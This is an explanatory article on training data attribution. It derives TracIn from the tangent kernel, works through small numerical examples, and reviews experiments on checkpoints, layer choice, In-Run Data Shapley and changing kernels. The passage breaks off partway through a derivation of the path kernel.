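# Tracing the influence of training examples along the training trajectory with tangent kernels

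## How a training step on one example changes the loss on another

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples shaped a machine-learning model's behaviour. It typically starts from one prediction, such as an image classifier mistaking a frog for a deer. The developers want to know which training images pushed the classifier toward that answer and which pushed it away. The example whose loss they want to explain is called the query example, or query, and may or may not be in the training set. One practical use is finding mislabelled training examples.

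Some methods follow the training run instead of working from the finished model alone. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each in response to a few examples. Every adjustment also changes the loss on inputs that weren't used to make it, including the query. If we can calculate how much one adjustment changed the query's loss, we can do the same for each step of the run and keep a running total. The calculation for one step takes a few lines of calculus, and its central object is the tangent kernel, which measures how strongly the network links two inputs.

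### The parts of a training step

A network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output, using parameters θ that training adjusts. A training example z = (x, y) pairs an input x with a label y, the output the network should give. The loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how far the network's output on x is from y. For numerical outputs, the loss is often half the squared difference. For classification, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

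The gradient ∇ℓ(θ, z) is the list of the loss's derivatives, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the opposite way. Plain gradient descent computes the gradient over the whole training set before every move, which is slow when the set is large. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a single example at a time, or a small random group called a minibatch. With a single example the update is

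θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

Here t counts the steps, and the learning rate η is a small positive number that scales each step. A visit is an update that uses z, and the trajectory of the run is the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, matters for judging errors. It measures curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move.

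### The first-order formula

Suppose the network takes a step on z, and let z′ = (x′, y′) be the query. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point. Applied to the query's loss, it gives

ℓ(θₜ₊₁, z′) = ℓ(θₜ, z′) + ∇ℓ(θₜ, z′) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) + terms of second order and higher

The dot stands for the dot product: multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. By the update rule, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ equals −η ∇ℓ(θₜ, z). Putting that in and dropping the higher terms leaves

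ℓ(θₜ, z′) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, z′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(θₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

The left side is the amount by which the query's loss falls. To first order, this equals the learning rate times the dot product of the two loss gradients. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) derive the formula in this form in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* and build their attribution method, TracIn, on it. With a minibatch of b examples, the step follows the average of their gradients, so the dot product on the right side becomes an average of b dot products, one per example.

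A step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the query's loss if the two gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposing directions. If the gradients are at right angles, the query's loss does not change to first order. Garima and colleagues call training examples with a positive score proponents of the query and those with a negative score opponents. The same sign convention applies here, so a positive score means that the example lowered the query's loss.

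When the query is z itself, the dot product is the squared length of one gradient and cannot be negative. A small enough step on an example therefore never raises that example's loss to first order. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) makes a similar argument for the loss over the whole training set under gradient descent, and notes that the guarantee does not extend to queries outside the training set. For those queries the dot product can take either sign, so a test loss may rise while the training loss falls, as sometimes happens in models that overfit.

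The largest of the dropped terms is ½η² ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)ᵀ H′ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), where H′ is the Hessian of the query's loss, and it is subtracted from the predicted fall. Ren's *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) puts the size of the remainder at η² times the squared size of the output gradients times the squared error on z. Ren argues that one can neglect it over a single step or a short stretch when the learning rate is small, but grants that higher-order effects can matter over a long run. That seems right, but whether the learning rate is small enough depends on its product with the curvature, because the first-order term shrinks in proportion to η and the next one in proportion to η². When the two gradients are almost at right angles, the first-order term nearly vanishes, so the remainder may be larger than it at any practical learning rate.

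The formula is also specific to plain SGD. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's step and carry over past gradients, so the substitution in the second line of the derivation has to change. The simplest such case uses a fixed table of learning rates, one for each pair of parameters, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* weights the dot product with that table.

### Error, kernel, error

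So far the argument would hold for any function with parameters and a loss. A network has more structure than that, because the parameters affect the loss only through the output. Take a network with a single output. The chain rule then splits the loss gradient into two factors:

∇ℓ(θ, z) = e(z) ∇f(x; θ)

The number e(z) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, or output error for short. For the loss ½(f(x) − y)² it is simply f(x) − y, the output minus the label. Splitting both gradients in this way turns the first-order formula into

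fall in the query's loss ≈ η · e(z′) · K(x′, x) · e(z)

K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′; θ) · ∇f(x; θ)

K is the empirical tangent kernel, also called the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK). "Empirical" means that it is computed for one actual network at its current parameters.

Read from right to left, the product starts with the output error on z, which sets how strongly and in which direction the step pushes the network's outputs on z. If the network already fits z, this error is close to zero and the step changes almost nothing, however much z resembles the query. With cross-entropy, the output error is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, the entry for that label is −0.9. At a probability of 0.99, the entry is −0.01, so the push at that output is ninety times weaker.

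To first order, the step on z changes the output on the query's input by −η K(x′, x) e(z). *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the kernel is large when two inputs have similar output gradients, so a step that moves the prediction on one tends to move the prediction on the other in a related direction. The kernel thus measures similarity as this particular network computes it, and two pictures that look alike to a person may still have unrelated gradients. Given the two inputs, the kernel depends only on the architecture and the current parameters, not on the labels or the choice of loss. If K(x′, x) were zero for every pair of different inputs, a network could memorise its training examples without learning anything about other inputs.

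The last factor is the output error on the query, which converts a change in the query's output into a change in its loss. If the output is too low and the step raises it, the loss falls. If the output was already right, any change raises the loss, but the first-order formula gives zero because the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum and the increase comes from curvature.

Most classifiers have one output per class, so each error is a vector and K(x′, x) is a matrix whose entries link each output on x to each output on x′. Ren works in this setting and tracks the logarithm of the query's predicted probabilities instead of its loss. This changes the form of the third factor but not the calculation. For the query's own label, that factor is minus the output error.

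Ren's experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, shows why the kernel alone doesn't determine whether a training step raises or lowers the loss on another example. A network took one step on an image of a 4, with a learning rate large enough to make the effects easy to see. Its predictions on an image of a 0 hardly changed. On an image of a 9, which looks more like a 4, the probability of the label "4" went up. The kernel between the 4 and the 9 is large, so the step pushed the network toward misreading the 9. Training on one example can therefore greatly increase the loss on a similar example with a different label.

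### What happens in very wide networks

The kernel K depends on the parameters, so it generally changes at every training step. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a limit in which K stays fixed during training. They studied fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, as the width (the number of units in each hidden layer) goes to infinity. The result depends on a scaling like theirs, which divides the signals into each layer by the square root of the previous layer's width.

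At the start of training, the parameters are random, so the kernel of an ordinary network is random too. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the width grows, this kernel converges to a fixed one that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function applied in the units and the variance of the initial parameters. They also proved that the kernel keeps this limiting value throughout training. The proof requires a nonlinear function with a bounded second derivative, and it covers any stretch of training over which the total push from the errors stays bounded as the network widens. Regression with a squared loss meets that condition. The kernel stays fixed because each unit changes less in a wider network, although the many small changes still add up to a large change in the output. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) extends the result to other architectures and covers separate SGD steps, whereas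 Jacot and colleagues treated training as a continuous flow.

A kernel held constant in this way is called a frozen kernel, and it would make attribution much easier. One could compute the kernel value for every training input and query before training, and only the errors would change from step to step. With a squared loss, the outputs would follow a linear differential equation with an exact solution. But Golikov (2020) points out in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* that the kernels of realistic networks change during training. In an experiment by Jacot and colleagues, the kernel grew visibly over 200 steps at a width of 500 and stayed almost fixed at a width of 10,000.

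The one-step formula still holds when the kernel changes during training, because it uses only the kernel at the parameters where the step begins. But because the kernel changes, we can't compute it once and use it for the whole run.

### A model with one parameter

We can check the formula by hand on a model with a single parameter w, f(x) = wx, and loss ½(wx − y)². The parameter starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The training set has two examples, A and B. Both have x = 1 and y = 1, as does the query.

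The first step trains on A. The output is 0 and should be 1, so the output error is −1. The derivative of wx with respect to w is x, which is 1, so the loss gradient is −1 × 1 = −1. The update moves w from 0 to 0 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. This raises the query's output from 0 to 0.5, and its loss falls from ½(0 − 1)² = 0.5 to ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125, a true drop of 0.375.

The output errors on A and on the query are both −1, and the kernel is 1 × 1 = 1, so the first-order formula gives a predicted decrease in the query's loss of 0.5 × (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 0.5. That would reduce the loss to zero, but a quarter of it remains after the step. The second-order term accounts for the difference. The Hessian of the query's loss is x² = 1, so the term is ½ × 0.5² × (−1)² × 1 = 0.125. Subtracting it from the first-order prediction gives the actual decrease, 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. The match is exact because the loss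 is quadratic in w.

The first-order formula overestimates the drop because it uses the starting error for the whole step, while the error on the query shrinks from −1 to −0.5 as w moves. Using the average error, −0.75, would give the right answer. A shorter step reduces the problem. At a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted drop is 0.1 and the true drop is 0.095, so the overestimate is a twentieth of the prediction instead of a quarter. The formula also makes A look better than it is when the step on A does harm. If the query's label were −1, the step would raise the query's loss by 0.625, but the predicted rise is only 0.5.

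This model is linear in its parameter w, so its output gradient is x for every value of w. The frozen kernel is therefore exact and did not contribute to the error. In a neural network, the outputs are nonlinear in the parameters, which adds a second source of curvature that can be positive or negative.

After the training step on A, the query's loss is only 0.125, so the step on B can lower it by at most that much, even though B is identical to A. A real run takes thousands of such steps, each starting from parameters that depend on all the earlier ones. How, then, can the total change in the query's loss be attributed to individual examples?

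## Dividing the loss change among the examples trained on

When SGD trains on one example at a time, every step of the run belongs to exactly one example. An obvious way to divide the total is to record the query's loss before and after each step and credit the difference to the example behind that step. Garima and colleagues take this as the idealised form of TracIn. If zₜ is the example used at step t, the score of a training example z for a query z′ is

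TracInIdeal(z, z′) = Σ [ℓ(θₜ, z′) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, z′)], summed over the steps t with zₜ = z

If the run visits an example twenty times, the example's total is the sum of twenty terms. The example may raise the query's loss on some visits and still be a proponent, meaning that its total is positive.

The scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss. To prove this, add them together. Every step used one example and only one, so each step's difference appears in the sum exactly once:

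Σ over all z of TracInIdeal(z, z′) = Σ over t = 0, …, T−1 of [ℓ(θₜ, z′) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, z′)] = ℓ(θ₀, z′) − ℓ(θ_T, z′)

The second equality holds because the loss after one step is the loss before the next, so the intermediate losses cancel.

The proof does not depend on the network, the loss function or the learning rate. It would even hold for an optimiser that carries over past gradients, although each step would then include gradients from earlier examples, and some of the credit would go to the wrong example. The property fixes only the total of the scores. Giving the whole fall in loss to one arbitrary example would also satisfy it, so TracIn's division has to be justified by its definition, which credits each example with what happened at its own steps. A score of 0.3 does not mean that the query's loss would end up 0.3 higher without the example, because every later step would then start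 from different parameters.

### Versions that can be computed

The idealised score has a practical drawback. Someone has to evaluate the query's loss at every step, and so has to choose the query before training begins. The first-order version replaces each difference with the one-step formula:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), summed over the steps t with zₜ = z

This also assumes that each step is small enough for the linear approximation to hold and, in this form, that training uses plain SGD. Each term is the learning rate times the two output errors and the tangent kernel, all evaluated at the parameters where that visit began. The scores now add up to the total fall in loss only approximately, and the discrepancy is the sum of the higher-order terms that the formula dropped.

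With minibatches, several examples share a step and the idealised definition no longer applies, since a single loss difference has no labels on it showing who caused which part. The first-order formula does split, into one dot product per example. Garima and colleagues give each of the b examples in the batch its own term:

TracIn(z, z′) = (1/b) Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), summed over the steps t whose minibatch contains z

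The added assumption is that the examples in a batch act independently, so the effect of the batch is the sum of their effects.

Both formulas still need the parameters at every visit, and few people store those. TracInCP makes do with k saved checkpoints, at steps t₁, …, t_k:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(θ at tᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(θ at tᵢ, z′), summed over the checkpoints i = 1, …, k

The derivation assumes that the run visits every example exactly once between neighbouring checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant in between. It also replaces the gradients at each visit with those at the next checkpoint, which may come almost a whole pass through the data later. The formula omits the factor 1/b, which doesn't affect a ranking because it is the same for every example.

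TracInCP ignores the order in which the run visited the examples. Garima and colleagues consider this something of an improvement, since another run would use a different order. They also interpret the formula as the effect an example would have had if the run had visited it at each checkpoint. Under this interpretation, one can score examples that were never in the training set, such as candidates for a future training set. However, these scores are not shares of the fall in loss, because the examples did not contribute to it.

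### The credits in the one-parameter model

The first step of the worked example trained on A, which moved w from 0 to 0.5 and lowered the query's loss from 0.5 to 0.125. The second step trains on B. The output is now 0.5 and should be 1, so the output error and the loss gradient are both −0.5, and w moves to 0.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.75. The query's loss falls to ½(0.75 − 1)² = 0.03125, a drop of 0.09375. The first-order formula gives B a credit of 0.5 × (−0.5) × 1 × (−0.5) = 0.125.

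| | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised TracIn (real loss change) | 0.375 | 0.09375 | 0.46875 |
| First-order TracIn | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| TracInCP, one checkpoint at the end | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |

The idealised credits add up to 0.5 − 0.03125 = 0.46875, as expected from the proof. The first-order credits add up to more than the query's entire initial loss. TracInCP with a single checkpoint at w = 0.75 gives a total that is too small, because all the errors have shrunk to −0.25 by then. If the checkpoint were at the start of the run instead, TracInCP would credit each example with 0.5.

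A and B are identical, yet A receives four times as much credit in the first two rows. If the run had taken B first, the credits would be swapped. The arithmetic is correct, since the step on A did lower the query's loss by more. But a TracIn score measures only how the steps on an example changed the query's loss in one particular run, so it is weak evidence of the example's value in general. TracInCP gives identical examples identical scores by construction.

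### The original experiments

Garima and colleagues tested the first-order approximation on MNIST, using a network with three hidden layers and about 240,000 parameters. For each of 100 random test images used as queries, they compared the predicted change in loss at each step with the actual change. The Pearson correlation was 0.978, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship.

That is a good result for single steps, but multiplying every prediction by the same positive factor doesn't change a correlation, so it would be the same if every prediction were a third too large.

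Their main test looked for mislabelled examples in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They first trained a model on the correct labels. They then gave 10% of the training images the wrong label that this model rated most likely, and trained again. Test accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 87.0%. They ranked all the training images by self-influence, the score of an example with itself as the query. They expected mislabelled images to score high because such images are outliers. Other images don't help the network fit the wrong label, so it has to learn that label from the mislabelled image itself.

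More than 80% of the altered images were in the first 20% of the TracInCP ranking. A random ranking would have put 20% of them there, and a perfect one all of them. The two other methods, the static influence function and representer points, found less than 50%. The static influence function uses only the final model. Representer points expresses a prediction as a weighted sum of similarities between the query and the training examples in the last hidden layer.

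Influence functions and TracInCP both used only the last layer of the network here, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well influence functions could do with the full network. The influence functions treated the layers below as frozen because the Hessian of the whole model required too much computation. On MNIST the model was small enough for both methods to use all the parameters, and TracIn again found more of the altered labels, although the influence functions there relied on a randomised approximation of the inverse Hessian.

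A more basic limitation is that the test uses only self-influence, the special case z′ = z, in which each term of TracIn is the learning rate times the squared length of a gradient. The test therefore confirms that mislabelled images have large gradients during training, which helps in finding them, but it does not show that the scores between different examples are right.

Garima and colleagues inspected the scores between different examples less formally. One query was the encyclopedia entry on Manuel Azaña, a president of the Second Spanish Republic, which a text classifier had to assign to one of 14 classes. The correct class was "office holder". The strongest opponents were entries labelled "artist" about a Polish poet and an American pop singer who were also politicians, and an Irish musician whose father was a politician. Training on these would plausibly teach the model to connect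 politics with artists. Before looking at the scores, the researchers had removed the training examples that the model misclassified. Such examples have large gradients, so in unfiltered rankings they turn up as strong proponents or opponents of many different queries, which makes them poor explanations of any one.

The experiments date from 2020 and used networks that were small by present standards. Researchers still discuss the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, devotes a subsection to it.

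### How to split a minibatch

The assumption that the members of a batch act independently fails when the loss has curvature. Suppose the one-parameter model trains on A and B in one minibatch. Each example's gradient contributes half of the step and moves w by 0.25, so w goes from 0 to 0.5 and the query's loss falls by 0.375. A's half alone would move w to 0.25 and lower the loss by ½ − ½(0.25 − 1)² = 0.21875. Adding B's half would lower it by another 0.15625. So A's contribution is 0.21875 if we count it first and 0.15625 if we count it second, and the training step gives no reason to prefer either order.

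A natural solution is to average over all the possible orders, which here gives A and B 0.1875 each, for a total of 0.375. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the profit of a joint enterprise among its participants. It is the only division that meets four conditions. A participant who never makes a difference gets nothing. Participants who always make the same difference get the same share. When the profits of two enterprises are added together, each participant's share is the sum of their shares in the two. The shares add up to the total profit.

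Earlier applications to machine learning computed Shapley values over the whole training set by retraining the model on many subsets, which is infeasible for a large network. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, compute them for one update at a time. They value each subset S of the minibatch by how much the query's loss would have changed at that step if the update had used only the gradients of S. From these changes they compute each example's Shapley value for the step, then add up its values over the run to get its In-Run Data Shapley value.

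An exact calculation for a batch of 16 would still involve 65,536 subsets at every step. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a Taylor expansion of the loss change. To first order each example's effect is independent of the others, so all the orders agree and the Shapley value is

ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

where ηₜ now includes the factor 1/b. Summed over the visits, this is first-order TracIn. (Wang and colleagues count a fall in the loss as negative, and the formulas here reverse their sign.) The second-order version subtracts a correction, so that the credit of z at step t becomes

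ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z) − ½ηₜ² ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)ᵀ H′ₜ Σⱼ ∇ℓ(θₜ, zⱼ)

Here H′ₜ is the Hessian of the query's loss at θₜ, and the sum runs over the whole minibatch, including z. The correction comes from the second-order part of the loss change, which is a sum over all pairs of examples in the batch. The term that involves only z is credited to z, and each term that involves z and another example is split equally between the two. For the batch of A and B, ηₜ is 0.25 and the credit is 0.25 − ½ × 0.0625 × 2 = 0.1875. This is the exact Shapley value because the loss in this model is quadratic.

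When the curvature is positive, the correction lowers the credit of an example whose gradient resembles those of the others in the batch. Wang and colleagues conclude that copies of an example share its value, but the formula supports this only for copies in the same minibatch. When A and B were in separate steps, the second-order credits equaled the actual loss changes, 0.375 and 0.09375, and the earlier copy still received most of the credit.

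The Shapley value's uniqueness, which Wang and colleagues emphasize, holds only once the game is defined, and that definition is a choice. Their game starts each step from the recorded run's parameters, so leaving an example out of one step doesn't affect the next. In *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) raise a broader form of this objection, arguing that Shapley-based valuations depend on many decisions by the practitioner that have little to do with the learning task, and that this threatens the fairness the method is supposed to deliver.

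The practical advance is a faster way to compute the scores. A direct implementation computes the gradient of every example in the batch separately, whereas normal training computes only their sum. Wang and colleagues use the fact that in a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the product of two vectors, the layer's input a and the error signal s from the layers above. The dot product of two such gradients is then (a · a′)(s · s′), so two short dot products replace one very long one. Ordinary training already computes both vectors if the query runs through the network along with the batch. When Wang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model on one GPU, ordinary training processed 76.2 examples per second. Computing the first-order scores reduced this to 70.5 and the second-order scores to 34.4, while the direct implementations processed only 4.2 and 1.8. By these figures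 the shortcut is 17 to 19 times faster than the direct method, although Wang and colleagues claim a factor of more than 30 in the accompanying text.

To check the approximation, they estimated the Shapley values for one GPT-2 training step by sampling 1,000 random orders of a batch of 16. The first-order scores had a typical error of about 0.0003, which is hard to judge without knowing how large the scores are. In the preprint of the same paper, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) reported that the error in the loss change for a single step was under 10% at first order and under 4% at second order.

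Wang and colleagues ran their main experiment on the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They trained GPT-2 on a random subset of about 10 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and scored each training text against the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores, even though the Pile's makers had already filtered the collection several times. They then removed all the texts with negative scores and trained a new model on the rest, which reached a test loss of 3.75 in around 25% fewer steps. Filtering with influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

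This is decent evidence that the sign of the score carries information about data quality. The scores came from a complete earlier run, however, so the result isn't a saving of 25%. Wang and colleagues found much low-quality material among the removed texts but grant that some may simply be unlike the validation set rather than bad. Because the scores were totals over a whole validation set, the experiment doesn't show whether the method can explain a single prediction.

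Wang and colleagues came closer to that in another experiment, where they had GPT-4 rewrite a training text to varying degrees. They used the new versions as queries and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts. The original ranked first for light paraphrases. For new texts that shared only its topic, it ranked about 142nd on average by the second-order scores, 292nd by influence functions, and around 20,900th by a standard measure of word overlap. The gradients evidently reflect more than shared wording. Wang and colleagues also argue that the owners of such texts deserve payment, but a ranking can't justify that conclusion.

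In-Run Data Shapley needs the queries before training starts, a restriction that checkpoints had removed. Its fast implementation also assumes SGD, whereas language models usually train with Adam. The preprint suggests using the SGD scores as a stand-in. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) derives a version for Adam by linearising the factor by which Adam rescales each step.

### Which checkpoints to use

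Users who don't know their queries in advance must use TracInCP and choose which checkpoints to include. Garima and colleagues usually took them at the ends of passes through the data, which fits the assumption that each example is visited once between checkpoints. They also advise choosing checkpoints where the loss falls steadily, and more of them where it falls faster. Checkpoints from the very beginning of training are a poor choice because the loss fluctuates there. Those from after convergence add little because the gradients are tiny, and using only the final model can give noisy scores.

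On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with the step-by-step first-order scores better than the last checkpoint did. Agreement rose with the number of checkpoints, and rose more when the loss was falling quickly around them. The learning rates in the formula seem to matter less. On CIFAR-10, weighting all the checkpoints equally gave similar results.

The advice is sensible, but it is a rule of thumb from small image classifiers. Different checkpoints also bring out different classes of mislabelled images, so the choice of checkpoints can skew the results without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues suggest using checkpoints as a fallback for their own method, but say it is unclear which ones to pick.

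### Which layers to use

The dot product of two gradients is a sum over parameters, so it is also a sum over layers, and one can compute TracIn for any layer separately. Many implementations use only the last layer to save memory. The scores then add up, approximately, to only the part of the fall in the query's loss that the changes in that layer account for.

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that the last layer is a particularly bad choice. By that point, they say, the network treats many examples alike, so most training examples have sizeable gradients there that point in opposing directions. Each example gets a large score even though the layer's parameters barely change. They call this the cancellation effect and measure it by multiplying the sum of the examples' gradient lengths by the learning rate, then dividing by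 how far the parameters moved.

Biases, the constants that a network adds to the outputs of its units, show the effect most clearly. Almost every example has a nonzero gradient for them. In a small news classifier, 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases. Their cancellation ratio was 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the weights.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether this matters by removing a query's strongest proponents, retraining, and recording how much the model's prediction for the correct class fell. They did the same with opponents, whose removal should raise the prediction. Leaving those 102 biases out of the dot products almost doubled the average fall, from 0.036 to 0.065.

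For language models, they propose using only the first layer, the word embeddings, which hold one vector of parameters for each word in the vocabulary. A text's gradient is zero for every word that does not occur in it, so only words that appear in both the training text and the query contribute to the dot product. When BERT was used to recognise toxic comments, removing the top proponents by last-layer scores lowered the prediction by 0.013 on average, while removing those chosen by embedding scores lowered it by 0.100. Removing the top opponents raised the prediction by 0.023 and 0.149 respectively. The results on two other tasks followed the same pattern.

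Such a score depends on more than the number of shared words, because the gradient of an embedding passes through all the layers above it and so depends on the context. When Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs containing "not", the dot product for that word was 0.34 between two sentences that used it as a plain negation and −0.05 between a plain negation and a sentence with "not only". Texts with no ordinary words in common still share the markers that the model adds at the beginning and end of each input, and those markers carry some of the influence.

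The evidence against using the last layer is stronger than the evidence for using the first. In the news classifier, scores from all the layers together did about as well as scores from the first layer, with 0.065 versus 0.077 for proponents and 0.046 versus 0.045 for opponents.

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute the explanation as well. They added label noise to eight language tasks, fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters, removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores and retrained. A layer's cancellation ratio correlated little or not at all with the accuracy that resulted from using that layer to score examples. For TracIn, the embeddings were the best choice only in the smallest model, RoBERTa-Large. In the larger models, attention layers in the first half of the network generally did better. On Llama-3.2 1B, no layer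 or method beat removing examples at random.

Yeh and colleagues explained one query at a time, whereas Vitel and Chhabra cleaned a dataset for a whole validation set. Vitel and Chhabra also computed their TracIn scores at a single checkpoint, so they did not trace the training run. Their results also depended on how they combined the scores. When they had each validation example vote for its lowest-ranked training examples instead of averaging the scores, TracIn on the last layer of Mistral 7B rose from 12th place among the configurations to a tie for first. No layer seems to be best across models and tasks. If using all the layers is impractical, it is probably worth testing a few on the task at hand.

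### Shrinking the gradients

Random projection reduces the computing resources needed to keep more of the layers. For a network with p parameters, the method uses a d × p matrix G, with d much smaller than p, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Multiplying a gradient by G compresses it from p numbers to d. Averaged over the choice of G, the dot product of two compressed gradients equals the dot product of the originals, and the random error shrinks as d grows.

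Garima and colleagues used this to compute compressed gradients for the training set once and reuse them for any number of queries. They joined the vectors from several checkpoints into one long vector per example, so that ordinary nearest-neighbour software could find the highest scores. For an image classifier with 1.28 million training images, they used three checkpoints and vectors of 1,472 numbers. The estimate is unbiased but not exact, and the error matters most for pairs whose true dot product is close to zero, so it affects the many weak scores in the middle of a ranking more than the strong ones at its ends.

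### Dividing the loss change among parameters

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divide the same fall in the loss among the parameters instead of the training examples. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each parameter's movement in a step by the slope of the loss along that parameter, and adds up the products over the run. A parameter helps if its movement lowers the loss and hurts if its movement raises it.

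For one SGD step and one query, the divisions among examples and among parameters can both be read from a table with a row for each example in the minibatch and a column for each parameter. Each cell holds ηₜ/b times the product of the query's and the example's loss derivatives with respect to that parameter. The cells sum to the first-order decrease in the query's loss. The row totals are the examples' TracIn credits, and the column totals are the allocation to the parameters. Computing TracIn on one layer means keeping only that layer's columns. The cancellation effect occurs when a column has large entries of both signs but a small total.

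Lan and colleagues evaluate the slope at intermediate points of the step as well as at its start, and integrate numerically along the path. In the one-parameter model, this amounts to using the average slope during the step on A, which gives the true drop of 0.375.

Lan and colleagues found that in any given training step, barely more than half of the parameters move in a direction that lowers the loss. Some entire layers move, on average over the whole run, in the direction that raises it. They measured this for the network's overall loss. If it also happens for the loss on a single query, the TracIn scores from such a layer would add up to a rise in that loss even though it fell.

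## The tangent kernel as it changes during training

TracIn uses the tangent kernel at every visit, so a run of 10,000 steps involves 10,000 kernels. Using a single kernel for the whole run would take much less computation. Three candidates are the frozen kernel from the start of training, the after-kernel, which is the kernel of the finished model, and the path kernel, which is the sum of the kernels along the trajectory. For a model that is linear in its parameters, the path kernel is the frozen kernel multiplied by the length of the run. In a neural network, the three kernels can differ greatly.

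### A kernel that grows a hundredfold

Two parameters are enough to show the problem. Let f(x) = abx, which is a network with two layers of one unit each and no nonlinearity. The derivative of the output with respect to a is bx, and with respect to b it is ax, so

K(x′, x) = (a² + b²) x′x

The factor a² + b² is 0.02 at a = b = 0.1 and 2 at a = b = 1, which is a hundred times larger.

Suppose SGD visits one training example at the start, when its output error is −1, and another at the end, when its output error is only −0.1. Both examples and the query have an input of 1. The early visit raises the query's output by 0.02η, and the late visit raises it by 0.2η. A kernel frozen at the start gives 0.02η and 0.002η instead, which makes the late contribution a hundred times too small and reverses the ranking of the two examples.

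We can also follow a whole run. Train on the single example x = 1, y = 1, starting from a = b = 0.1, with a squared loss. Let the steps become infinitely small, and measure time t as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The two parameters stay equal, and the output p = ab obeys

dp/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

This is the logistic equation, whose solution is an S-shaped curve. The output starts at 0.01, passes 0.5 at t = 2.3 and reaches 0.99 at t = 4.6. If training stops there, the kernel has grown from 0.02 to 1.98, and its average over time is exactly 1. The table shows what happens if we hold the kernel constant.

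| Kernel | Value | Output at t = 4.6 | Time at which the output passes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, changing | 0.02 to 1.98 | 0.99 | 2.3 |
| Frozen at the start | 0.02 | 0.10 | 34 |
| Average along the path | 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Taken at the end | 1.98 | 0.9999 | 0.35 |

A model trained with the starting kernel has barely begun to learn by the time the real model has finished. The final kernel gives nearly the right output but places most of the learning far too early. The average kernel gives exactly the right final output because, with one training example and a squared loss, the remaining error depends only on the sum of the kernel over time. With several examples whose errors shrink at different times, the average generally no longer gives the exact output.

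In this model the kernel changes only in size, but with a second input feature it can also change sign. Let f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labeled 1. The kernel between them is b₁b₂. If training starts at a = 0.1, b₁ = 0.1 and b₂ = −0.1, the kernel is −0.01, so a step that raises the output on one input lowers it on the other. Gradient descent with very small steps ends near a = 1.19 and b₁ = b₂ = 0.84, where the kernel is 0.71 and a step that raises one output also raises the other. An influence estimate that uses the kernel frozen at its starting value would then count helpful visits as harmful.

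### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived a formula for the final output that takes all of these changes into account. The loss is a sum over the training examples z₁, …, z_m, with zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), and every step uses all of them. As the learning rate shrinks to zero, gradient descent turns into a differential equation known as gradient flow:

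dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ) = −Σᵢ e(zᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

By the chain rule, the output on the query's input changes at the rate ∇f(x′; θ) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation turns each dot product of output gradients into a tangent kernel:

df(x′)/dt = −Σᵢ eₜ(zᵢ) Kₜ(x′, xᵢ)

The subscript t means that we evaluate the error and the kernel at the parameters of that moment. Integrating from the start of training to its end at time T gives

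f_T(x′) = f₀(x′) − Σᵢ ∫ eₜ(zᵢ) Kₜ(x′, xᵢ) dt

This already divides the change in the output among the training examples. The last step of the proof multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel P(x′, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x′, xᵢ) dt:

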